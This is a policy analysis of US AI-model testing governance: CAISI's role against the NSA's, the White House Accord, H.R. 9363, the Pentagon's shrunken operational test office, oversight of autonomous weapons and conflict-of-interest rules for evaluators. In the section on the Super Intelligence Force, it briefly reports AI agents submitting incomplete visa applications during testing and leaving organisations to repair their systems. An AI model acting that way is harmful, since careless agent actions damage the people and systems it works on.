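The wording only partly supports the claim that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. Three departments build the benchmark together, and the NSA director takes part on the Defense Secretary's behalf. The next sentence of the text assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, and that phrase has two possible meanings.

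It could mean the determination of the threshold, since that is the only determination the previous sentence requires. The NSA director would then make the final decision on where to set the threshold, but the order wouldn't assign anyone to apply it to a particular model. The order provides only that developers can "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model qualifies.

The phrase could also mean the designation of a particular model, in which case the three departments set the threshold together and the NSA director decides which models cross it. This reading makes better sense of the order, because otherwise two consecutive sentences would give the same decision to different people. Neither reading clearly gives both jobs to the NSA alone.

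In practice the NSA may still dominate, because it knows far more about breaking into networks than the Treasury does and the other departments may defer to it. The benchmark and the threshold are both secret, so only someone with access to the classified record could find out, by checking who proposed the threshold, who objected and whether anything changed as a result.

The departments must consult the Commerce Department, which represents CAISI here, while they build the process, but the NSA director can make the determination without consulting it. Cairncross and Kratsios must be consulted at both stages. If CAISI's officials do now report to those two men, CAISI's findings might influence the decision through them, a route the order itself doesn't provide.

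Under the voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". Public release may come later. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to this access. Developers can also work with the government to choose the partners who get the model early, so that operators of power grids, banks and other vital services can strengthen their defences.

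Section 3 also provides that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models, so officials cannot use it to make the voluntary review compulsory. But section 5 leaves departments' legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. A developer could therefore decline the 30-day review and release its model, and the Commerce Department could then cut off its foreign customers. After what happened to Mythos and Fable, a company might not see the review as entirely voluntary.

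The order doesn't require CAISI to stop publishing, either. It calls for sharing the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and section 3 contains nothing about unclassified reports. Cairncross may have had good reasons for the June instruction, but it did not come from the order's text.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created another centre of authority on 4 October, when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The group has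 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

In a television interview reported by MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". His main example was that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He said that the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems, and that the force was considering mandatory incident reports.

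Incident reports would help testers learn which dangers they had missed. But the reports would come after something had gone wrong, and CAISI is valuable mainly for finding problems beforehand. Clayton did not say in these remarks who would do that work.

The choice of leaders also suggests that the administration sees AI safety largely as a national security matter. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that this framing favours executive discretion and secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence is some evidence against Toh's view, since the Federal Trade Commission protects consumers. But Clayton leads the group, and as intelligence director he is used to keeping findings secret.

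### What the White House Accord leaves for government testers

On 29 September, a few days before he announced the force, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business. According to Crowell & Moring's summary of the one-page document, each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the arrangement.

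The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the document suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

When the Associated Press wrote about the Accord in November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' progress. Officials and company representatives met on 3 December and agreed some dates, which the White House announced in a statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal teams, hire the external auditors and announce how they will put their internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

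These audits would differ from a government assessment. An auditor checks whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work properly. It could correctly report that a company detects most attempts to misuse its model, even if nobody outside the company has measured how much the model would help an attacker who got past those safeguards. Someone still has to measure that, and an auditor paid by the company may have neither the skills nor the security clearance to do it.

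Government testers could also give rival companies' models the same test, which an auditor working for one company can't easily do. They could test Chinese models, whose developers haven't signed the Accord, and check the auditors by repeating some of their work. The four layers include none of these jobs. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, told the Associated Press that the mission of government evaluators becomes unclear when the largest companies are encouraged to set up or hire their own evaluators.

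CAISI may still be given a role. Transformer noted in July that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary standards for AI models, but that was before the Accord and Fall's departure.

### Does it help to be close to the White House?

The Mythos case offers the strongest argument for moving CAISI's officials to the White House. CAISI had people who could explain what the model could do, but they had little influence on the decision. Accurate findings are of limited use if they reach the decision-makers late, or through a department that is losing an argument with the White House. An official who works for Cairncross might be involved in the decision from the beginning.

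Some people told the Associated Press that closeness could also bring more money. That is possible but less persuasive, because NIST had already asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget before anyone reported the move, and Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre needed more resources. He could keep supporting the centre without becoming its staff's boss.

Political pressure could lead to false alarms as well as false clearances, depending on which advisers had the most influence with the president at the time. Critics worry that the White House will soften findings to please the industry, and some of its advisers do have that inclination. The investor David Sacks, who has continued to advise the White House since giving up his job as its AI adviser, has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. But Cairncross and Bessent have pushed for security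 to carry more weight, and parts of the administration have been openly hostile to Anthropic. An official who wanted to restrict a particular company's model could have a reason to exaggerate its dangers.

CAISI's place within NIST, two levels below the Commerce Secretary, did little to protect it in 2026. The White House removed its director and, according to the Journal's sources, took down its notice and stopped its reports. Its staff had many of the disadvantages of being close to power but little of the influence. Anyone who wants CAISI to stay in NIST should explain what would prevent a repeat.

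NIST may still offer a weaker protection, because the White House has to ask someone when it wants to change a report that belongs to a Commerce Department laboratory. That person may object, keep the email or talk to a reporter. Several of the 2026 events became public in roughly this way. If the testers work directly for the official who wants the change, the same request can look like ordinary editing.

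CAISI could have the benefits of access and keep this protection. Its director could have a right to brief the White House in person, while NIST kept the written findings and a record of any changes that senior officials requested. A bill before Congress would provide part of this arrangement.

### What the AI Security and Innovation Act would fix in law

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would give CAISI the legal basis it lacks by requiring the Commerce Secretary to maintain a testing centre within NIST. The latest available text is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials.

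The centre would be legally required to evaluate American and foreign systems, and to offer developers voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests. It would also have to publish a definition of the systems it covers, whereas the threshold under the executive order is secret.

Two provisions address CAISI's lack of influence. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council and Kratsios's office. If this had been law in June, Fall would have had a strong claim to take part in the early discussions about Mythos, though the officials there could still have ignored him.

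The protection for publication is weaker. The director "may" publish the centre's evaluations when he or she considers it appropriate, subject where practicable to NIST's usual internal review. This would give a director a legal argument against an instruction like the one in June. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so it would have given Burns no more protection than he had. A Secretary who disliked a report could replace the director with someone less keen to publish.

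Companies would also keep some control over what the public learns. The centre would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had supplied, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Developers would probably share more on these terms. But if a company gave the centre evidence that its own model was dangerous, its lawyers could argue that the government could not use that evidence to restrict the model. It is less clear whether this rule would cover the results of the centre's own tests on a model the company had lent it.

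The bill's $20 million a year would run from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, and the Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries above normal government pay. Some lawmakers wanted more money, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. The section would expire five years after becoming law, and Congress would have to act again for the centre to continue.

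The Secretary "may" also study whether to move the centre out of NIST. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security work. But each department has its own interests, and the Pentagon is a large customer for the systems the centre would test.

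The Great American AI Act, a broader proposal, would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The discussion draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would also authorise $100 million and have CAISI license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI developers. Companies would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Transformer reported in July that the draft had little chance of passing in this Congress because most Democrats thought its limits on state AI laws were too broad.

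H.R. 9363 has got further. The House science committee approved it in late June, the last step reported, and it still needs to pass both chambers. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

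## How do armed forces keep testers apart from those who want the system?

Even if Congress writes CAISI into law, CAISI's testers will still work for officials who may want a particular result. Armed forces have long had the same problem with weapons. A service that has spent ten years and billions of dollars on a new vehicle wants it to pass, and the officers who test it may depend on that service for their next promotion. The Pentagon's main remedy has been an office that judges the tests, buys nothing and answers directly to the Defense Secretary. That office has shrunk since 2025, and Congress has asked a different group, mostly technology and purchasing officials, to design the assessment of military AI.

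### What the operational test office does

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. Lawmakers worried that weak weapons were entering service after inadequate tests, according to Lebanon 24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, an Arabic account of an article in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. The services still have their own test teams, but the Director's office approves the plans for the most important tests, observes them and gives its own opinion of the results.

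Engineers might first check that a radar can detect an aircraft at a certain distance. In a later operational test, ordinary crews use the radar in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, perhaps with jamming, bad weather and too little sleep. AI needs operational testing at least as much, because a model that summarises reports accurately in a laboratory may do worse when the reports are incomplete and a hurried analyst accepts whatever it writes.

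Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code protects the office's independence. The president appoints the director, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The director reports to the Defense Secretary without any other official reviewing the report first, and can see whatever records the job requires. The director also sends Congress an annual report, which makes it harder for the Secretary to keep unwelcome findings from lawmakers. Under a related law, a major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether they showed that the weapon works in combat.

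The director has no veto, however. The Secretary can read that a weapon did badly and buy it anyway.

The office had an early success with the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun mounted on a tank chassis. The gun had already cost about $1.8 billion when the army tested it in 1985. The office's first director, Jack Krings, concluded that it didn't protect friendly forces adequately in simulated combat and was out of action too often. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August. He might have done so without Krings, since the gun already had many critics in Congress and the press, but the tests made it much harder for the army to defend.

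The office had less effect on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship. From about 2010 its annual reports warned that the ship was unlikely to survive in serious combat, and anyone who wanted to argue against the programme could read them. In 2014 the Pentagon reduced the number it planned to buy, but the navy continued to order the ships and later retired several of them long before the end of their expected lives.

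### The 2025 cut

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to stop any work the law didn't require and to cut its staff. It had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), and the order let it keep 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Hegseth also replaced the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, with Carroll Quade, a navy testing official. The Senate had not confirmed either man for the job, so O'Toole did not have that protection.

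Some accounts describe a cut of about three-quarters instead of half. They appear to start from the office's authorised posts, which outnumbered its staff. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the authorised figures, from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

| What the figure counts | Before | After |
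|---|---|---|
| People in post | 94 (82 civilian, 12 military) | 30 civilians, 15 military and one senior leader, under the order |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapons programmes the office oversees | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

Hegseth justified the changes by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Dismissing about 50 civilians would save far less than that, so most of the savings presumably came from contractor support, which Hegseth ended within seven days. The office could ask to have some contractors back after 60 days, but the Deputy Secretary would review the request. A test office that has to ask the department's leaders for technical help is less independent than its legal status suggests.

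The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that the department would waste far more on faulty weapons than it would save by cutting the office, and that troops would go into combat with equipment nobody had properly checked. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, warned that the cut weakened oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

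GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which a Senate committee requested, is better evidence than either side's predictions. The office's remaining staff told the auditors that they were responsible for more programmes, often outside their fields, and that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare. The auditors concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but didn't identify a weapon that had. The drop in the number of programmes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some had finished testing, merged or ended.

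GAO's published findings, as Military Times reports them, don't discuss AI separately, so the effect of the cut on AI testing is uncertain, but there are two reasons for concern. Testing AI takes skills that many weapons testers don't have, and a smaller office is less able to hire or train specialists. The Pentagon also has a faster route for buying new systems, called the middle tier of acquisition, and in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on it. Staff worried that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. AI-enabled weapons bought this way might get no independent operational assessment.

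By August 2026 the office had also taken its annual reports off the public web, including ones that had been there for years. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), although the law requires the office to publish the reports online. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to combine details into a profile of American weaknesses.

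That is a reasonable worry about future reports, but withdrawing old ones achieves little when other governments have had years to copy them. Lebanon 24 notes that the Biden administration had already tried to give the reports a marking that would have prevented publication, but backed down after protests. Congress can still receive the reports, but outside engineers who might spot errors in them cannot.

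### Who will assess the Pentagon's AI models?

Section 1533 of the defence act for 2026 created the Pentagon's cross-functional team both to help the department evaluate AI models and to enable "the rapid development or procurement" of them. An official who wanted to buy a model quickly and a tester who wanted another month to examine it could both claim to serve the team's purpose.

Besides the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the team, the members the law names come from:

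- the offices of the chief information officers and chief AI officers across the department, the services and the combatant commands, which direct military operations
- the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering
- the offices of the services' acquisition executives, who are in charge of buying equipment.

Most of these people develop, buy or run technology for a living. They know a lot about AI, and some have probably dealt with systems that didn't work. But the law doesn't name the operational test office as a member, even though it is the part of the Pentagon whose job is to give an opinion that buyers may not like. The Secretary could add it as an extra member.

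The team is responsible for all three parts of a safety judgement. It writes the testing procedures and performance standards, decides how demanding an assessment each kind of use needs, and designs the process for approving uses. The law also requires procedures for accepting other agencies' assessments, so CAISI's results could count towards the Pentagon's requirements. That would bring in some evidence from people outside the department.

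The team's leader has an unusually strong interest in the results. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, quotes the current Chief Digital and AI Officer, Cameron Stanley, saying "we are building an interoperable network of AI agents" to help commanders. Under section 1533, whoever holds his post also leads on AI in the department's business systems. People designing a check would not normally rely on an official to test his own projects scrupulously, though Stanley may do so.

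The compulsory assessment applies only to "major" AI systems, which have at least 500 users in the department each year and affect an important information system. Systems still in research are exempt. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The assessment could therefore miss a tool that helps 40 officers choose targets but cover a widely used program for drafting staff evaluations.

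The law sets these deadlines:

| Date | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on AI in particular fields |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment method |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing its major AI systems |
| 30 June 2030 | Choose a successor to the team |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team |

The department must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, so missing a deadline doesn't trigger a briefing. The law doesn't require a public announcement either. There seems to be no public confirmation that the department set up the team by June 2026 or later, though it may have done so without announcing it.

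Meanwhile, on 5 June 2026 Trump signed a security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave Hegseth 120 days to revise purchasing procedures so that the department could quickly adopt the most advanced models. That period ended in early October, about eight months before the team has to finish its method. Basumallik and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone would coordinate the two efforts. If nobody does, officials may buy and come to depend on models before agreeing how to assess them, which would make it harder to act on a bad result.

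### Who approves autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, go through a separate review under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so a commander might judge the situation, decide to send the weapon and then let it operate by itself.

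Three officials normally have to approve the weapon before formal development begins: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops use it, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. The policy official is a useful counterweight to the officials responsible for developing and buying weapons. But the director of the operational test office isn't one of the approvers, so a director who thought the testing inadequate would have no formal means of stopping the weapon.

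Any of these officials can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review when there is an "urgent military need". Since the 2026 defence act, the department has had to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a secret annex. Lawmakers learn of the waiver only after the Deputy Secretary grants it, and perhaps after troops have used the weapon. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress should also require a notice whenever the department extends a waiver, since a temporary exception could otherwise last for years.

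Under NSPM-11, Hegseth had to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026. No revised version seems to have become public. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Such disagreement can affect which systems get this review, because officials apply it only to those they classify as autonomous weapons.

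Software that recommends targets is a borderline case, because a person still gives the order but may have only seconds to examine a recommendation. Bloomberg reported that in April 2026 the Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The doctrine also says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal problems, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions. The doctrine and the official's statement can both be true, since the doctrine describes future systems and the official described current practice. If such systems are introduced, a review that covers the weapon but not the software choosing its targets will miss much of the danger.

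### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress also told the Pentagon to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists today. Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must write a policy for evaluating and controlling such systems, including ways for people to override them. The operational test office isn't a listed member of this committee either, though the Secretary can add it, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

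The committee's members are senior enough to change how the whole department works, but they are very busy. The law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires only one meeting every three months. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee closes at the end of that year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the members will send deputies and do just enough to satisfy the law. By 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating the committee, they had found no public sign that it existed.

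The Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, whereas section 1533 doesn't require anything the cross-functional team produces to be published. If the report appears on time, outsiders will see whether the department intends to let anyone other than its technology officials evaluate these systems.

### What the 2027 defence bill might change

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 could strengthen the checks on military AI but also give testers less time. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, contains three relevant sections.

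Section 1501 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The department couldn't punish service members, civilian staff or contractors solely for reporting a problem in good faith. For some incidents, the department would have to confirm that a fix was in place before anyone continued to use the system. The programme would help a tester whose superiors had ignored a warning, and it would provide evidence from real use, which laboratory tests can't supply.

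Section 1512 would have the Chief Digital and AI Officer create a process for putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms, with a target of 30 days from their public release. The process would have to include security tests and comply with existing testing rules. The officer would have to report to Congress each year on progress towards the 30-day target, but the section sets no comparable target for finding faults. The same person would therefore be responsible for meeting the 30-day target and for leading the team that writes the assessment method, even though a thorough assessment could cause the officer to miss that target.

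Section 1513 would require a new policy on autonomous weapons within a year. It would also cover software that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force, and would call for operational testing in proportion to the risk. This would close much of the gap in the current directive.

The Senate armed services committee's version would authorise a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to conduct operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth started planning a similar Autonomous Warfare Command in September, under the name Project Agincourt. The plan already assigns operational testing, training and deployment to a single task force. The department was still setting deadlines for the planning in early December, according to Vincent (2026), in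 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If the command goes ahead, the people who test an autonomous weapon could work for the commander who asked for it. The operational test office might still oversee them, but it has fewer people to do so.

It isn't clear how much of this will become law. The House passed its bill, which includes an incident-reporting programme, on 22 July, but Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version a week earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the two chambers still hadn't agreed by mid-November. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised to examine the Pentagon more closely.

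### Britain's rules on dependable AI

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI in defence. The policy covers military AI generally, including office software, targeting tools and weapons. Teams must consider ethical and safety risks from the design stage onwards, keep testing a system after it enters service, and seek more senior approval for riskier uses. Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure its staff follow the policy.

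The British policy covers small, dangerous systems that the American 500-user limit might exclude. It also makes one person responsible, whereas it can be hard to tell who is responsible in a large American committee. But that person belongs to the organisation that wants to use the system, and may have to tell its commander that a favourite project isn't ready. The ministry can also change the policy, JSP 936, without a vote in Parliament. For AI, Britain has no close equivalent of a test director who can report a failure directly to the legislature.

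### Speed, knowledge and a separate opinion

Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the department should accept more failures when it buys weapons so that troops face fewer dangers in combat. A unit under attack from drones may be safer with an imperfect defence this month than with a well-tested one next year. AI strengthens the argument, because developers replace their models so often that a model may be out of use by the time a year-long test of it ends.

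People close to the fighting also know things that a distant tester doesn't, such as which mistakes would get someone killed and which would merely be annoying. They may notice that a test leaves out conditions they face. Without operators on its staff, even a careful test office could easily measure the wrong thing.

But operators can contribute this knowledge without controlling the verdict. They can help design the test and use the system during it, while someone outside their chain of command writes the assessment. The operational test office has worked roughly this way for decades. Independent testers can also join a project at the start, so that they find faults while these are cheap to correct.

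Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, includes some sensible ways to save time. A service can't repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless something important has changed, and officials can grant temporary approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Yet the memo puts more pressure on officials who reject a request than on those who approve one. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, while ExecutiveGov mentions no similar duty for one who approves, so most officials would learn that approving is less trouble.

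The department could correct the imbalance with little delay by asking whoever approves a system despite a tester's objection to sign an explanation too. This is probably unnecessary for a program that sorts invoices, since someone can reverse its mistakes. For software that helps to choose targets, the operational test office could give a short written opinion based on the evidence available by the commander's deadline. The commander could still use the software that day, but would know what the tester thought was wrong with it.

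## What conflicts of interest do assessors have, and what limits them?

A tester has a conflict of interest if they have a stake that could make their assessment less honest, such as shares in a rival laboratory or hopes of a job with the developer. A whole team can have one too, if it relies on the companies it tests or belongs to a department that promotes them. People with conflicts often do honest work, but outsiders can rarely tell whether they did, so ethics rules mostly restrict the stake itself.

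American law restricts the stakes of individual officials in some detail. It does much less about teams and departments.

### What federal law forbids

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take a substantial part in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the law applies to an evaluator who only writes a report as well as to the official who acts on it. Employees must also consider the financial interests of their spouse, minor children and business partners, of any outside organisation they serve, and of any company with which they are negotiating about a job.

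A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or a narrow group of them. The term would probably cover a test of one company's model but not a debate about national AI strategy. The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the employee's interest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines this as a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss, however small the amount.

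An employee with such an interest normally recuses herself, meaning she takes no part in the matter. She can also sell the asset, which is called divestment. If her agency orders the sale, she may be able to defer the tax on her profit, provided she gets a certificate before she sells.

Alternatively, the official who appointed her can grant a waiver. She must first disclose the interest in full, and the official must decide in writing that it is too small to be likely to affect her work. The White House granted David Sacks waivers in 2025, when he was its AI adviser and still had investments in the field. Anyone can ask for a copy of a waiver, but the agency may remove whatever the freedom of information law exempts, which could include most of the explanation if the waiver concerned a classified test.

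Small shareholdings are exempt if the shares are publicly traded. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, an employee can work on a matter if her family owns no more than $15,000 of shares in the companies directly involved. If the shares are in other companies that the matter would affect, such as competitors, the limit is $25,000 across all affected companies. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the first limit from $5,000 and introduced the exemption for companies not directly involved.

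### An evaluator with shares in a rival

Suppose a CAISI evaluator named Dana owns shares in Anthropic, and CAISI asks her to test a new OpenAI model. A bad result might delay OpenAI's release and send customers to Anthropic. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, while OpenAI is still private, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The two companies' shares therefore fall under different rules.

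If Dana has $20,000 of Anthropic shares, she can probably run the test. In a very similar example in the regulations, a drug committee member who owns $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only competing drug may still review the new one. But Dana couldn't test an Anthropic model, because the limit would then be $15,000.

| What Dana, her spouse and minor children own | Can she test an OpenAI model? | Can she test an Anthropic model? |
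|---|---|---|
| $12,000 of Anthropic shares | Yes | Yes |
| $20,000 of Anthropic shares | Yes | Not without a waiver |
| $20,000 of Anthropic shares and $10,000 of shares in Google's parent, Alphabet | Not without a waiver, if the test would also affect Google | Not without a waiver |
| $1,000 of OpenAI shares | Not without a waiver | Not without a waiver |
| $100,000 in a diversified fund that holds some Anthropic shares | Yes | Yes |

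A sudden rise in share price could also give Dana a conflict of interest. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and they began trading at $111.50, according to HuffPost Greece's *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια*. If Dana had bought 230 shares at the offering price, her holding would have risen from $19,090 to $25,645 when trading opened. Once she knew this, she would have had to leave the OpenAI test, sell some shares or seek a waiver.

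The table assumes that the test result would directly and predictably affect the companies. For a research study that nobody uses to make decisions, Dana could argue that any effect is speculative. That argument has been harder to make since June, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official as saying that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate, which led to further changes before the models returned. An evaluator with shares in a competitor would have had a financial stake in how long their return took.

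### Old employers, friends and next jobs

Dana would still face some restrictions after selling her shares. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships*, officials who have recently left a company should stay out of matters involving it for a year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The period is two years if the company made them a "covered payment", broadly an unusual payment connected with their move into government. USDA's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* gives the example of someone who left a firm two months ago and has no remaining ties to it. That person still can't recommend the winner of a contract the firm is competing for.

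This restriction covers the old employer but not its rivals. A researcher who spent years at Anthropic competing with OpenAI could test an OpenAI model immediately after leaving. Under a catch-all provision, employees should also consider any other circumstance that could raise doubts about their impartiality. In the official example, a Pentagon employee testing a jet engine could reasonably decide to step aside because his lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. Such cases are probably common in frontier AI, a small field in which many testers and developers have studied or worked together. But an agency may never learn of a friendship unless the employee mentions it.

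The agency can authorise an employee to take part anyway. It weighs how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the employee has and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. On a small team, the difficulty of reassigning work will often favour letting the employee continue. The agency doesn't have to put its decision in writing unless the employee asks, so a reviewer might never discover why a former OpenAI engineer was allowed to test an OpenAI model. CAISI could easily fix this by adding a signed note recording the decision to the test file.

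The law is weaker on future jobs. Section 208 stops Dana from testing a company's model while she is negotiating with the company about a job. After she leaves government, she faces the limits summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012):

- She can never represent the company before the government on a specific matter that she worked on substantially.
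- For two years, she can't represent it on specific matters that were under her official responsibility.
- If she was a senior official, she can't try to influence her former agency on anyone's behalf for one year, the "cooling-off" period.

All three limits concern contact with the government, so Dana could still take a job with the company whose model she had just tested. She could spend her first week there helping colleagues prepare for CAISI's next test, as long as someone else talked to the government. The third limit probably wouldn't apply to her, because the specialists CAISI hopes to hire would earn too little. According to NIH's *One-Year Cooling Off Period for Senior Employees*, it generally covers people whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of a certain executive rate, or just under $200,000.

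### Recruiting from the laboratories

Collin Burns, whom the White House removed as CAISI's director after four days, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The usual remedy would have been for Burns to stay out of Anthropic's tests for a year while a deputy ran them. He could not have supervised the deputy, since the law treats active supervision as taking part. His recusal would have been awkward because Anthropic is one of CAISI's five main partners, but CAISI could still have used his knowledge in its work on the other four.

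Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, or making them behave as their developers intend. Until he joined the government in 2024, he was also a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. The one-year restriction on both relationships has expired. Some critics of his appointment objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously. The ethics rules don't count moral views as a conflict. A team can guard against one person's views by including people who disagree, but it shouldn't ask that person to recuse himself because of them.

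Governments have good reason to hire from these companies, since few people elsewhere have trained a frontier model. Someone who has is more likely to know which tools will bring out a model's full ability, and to notice when a low score reflects a badly designed test. NTV's *İngiltere hükümetindeki görevi için hissesini satmıştı. Milyonlarca doları kaçırdı* (2026) reports that AISI's technical staff of more than 100 includes former experts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A team without such people would have fewer personal conflicts, but it would often have to rely on the developer to tell it whether the team's tests were fair.

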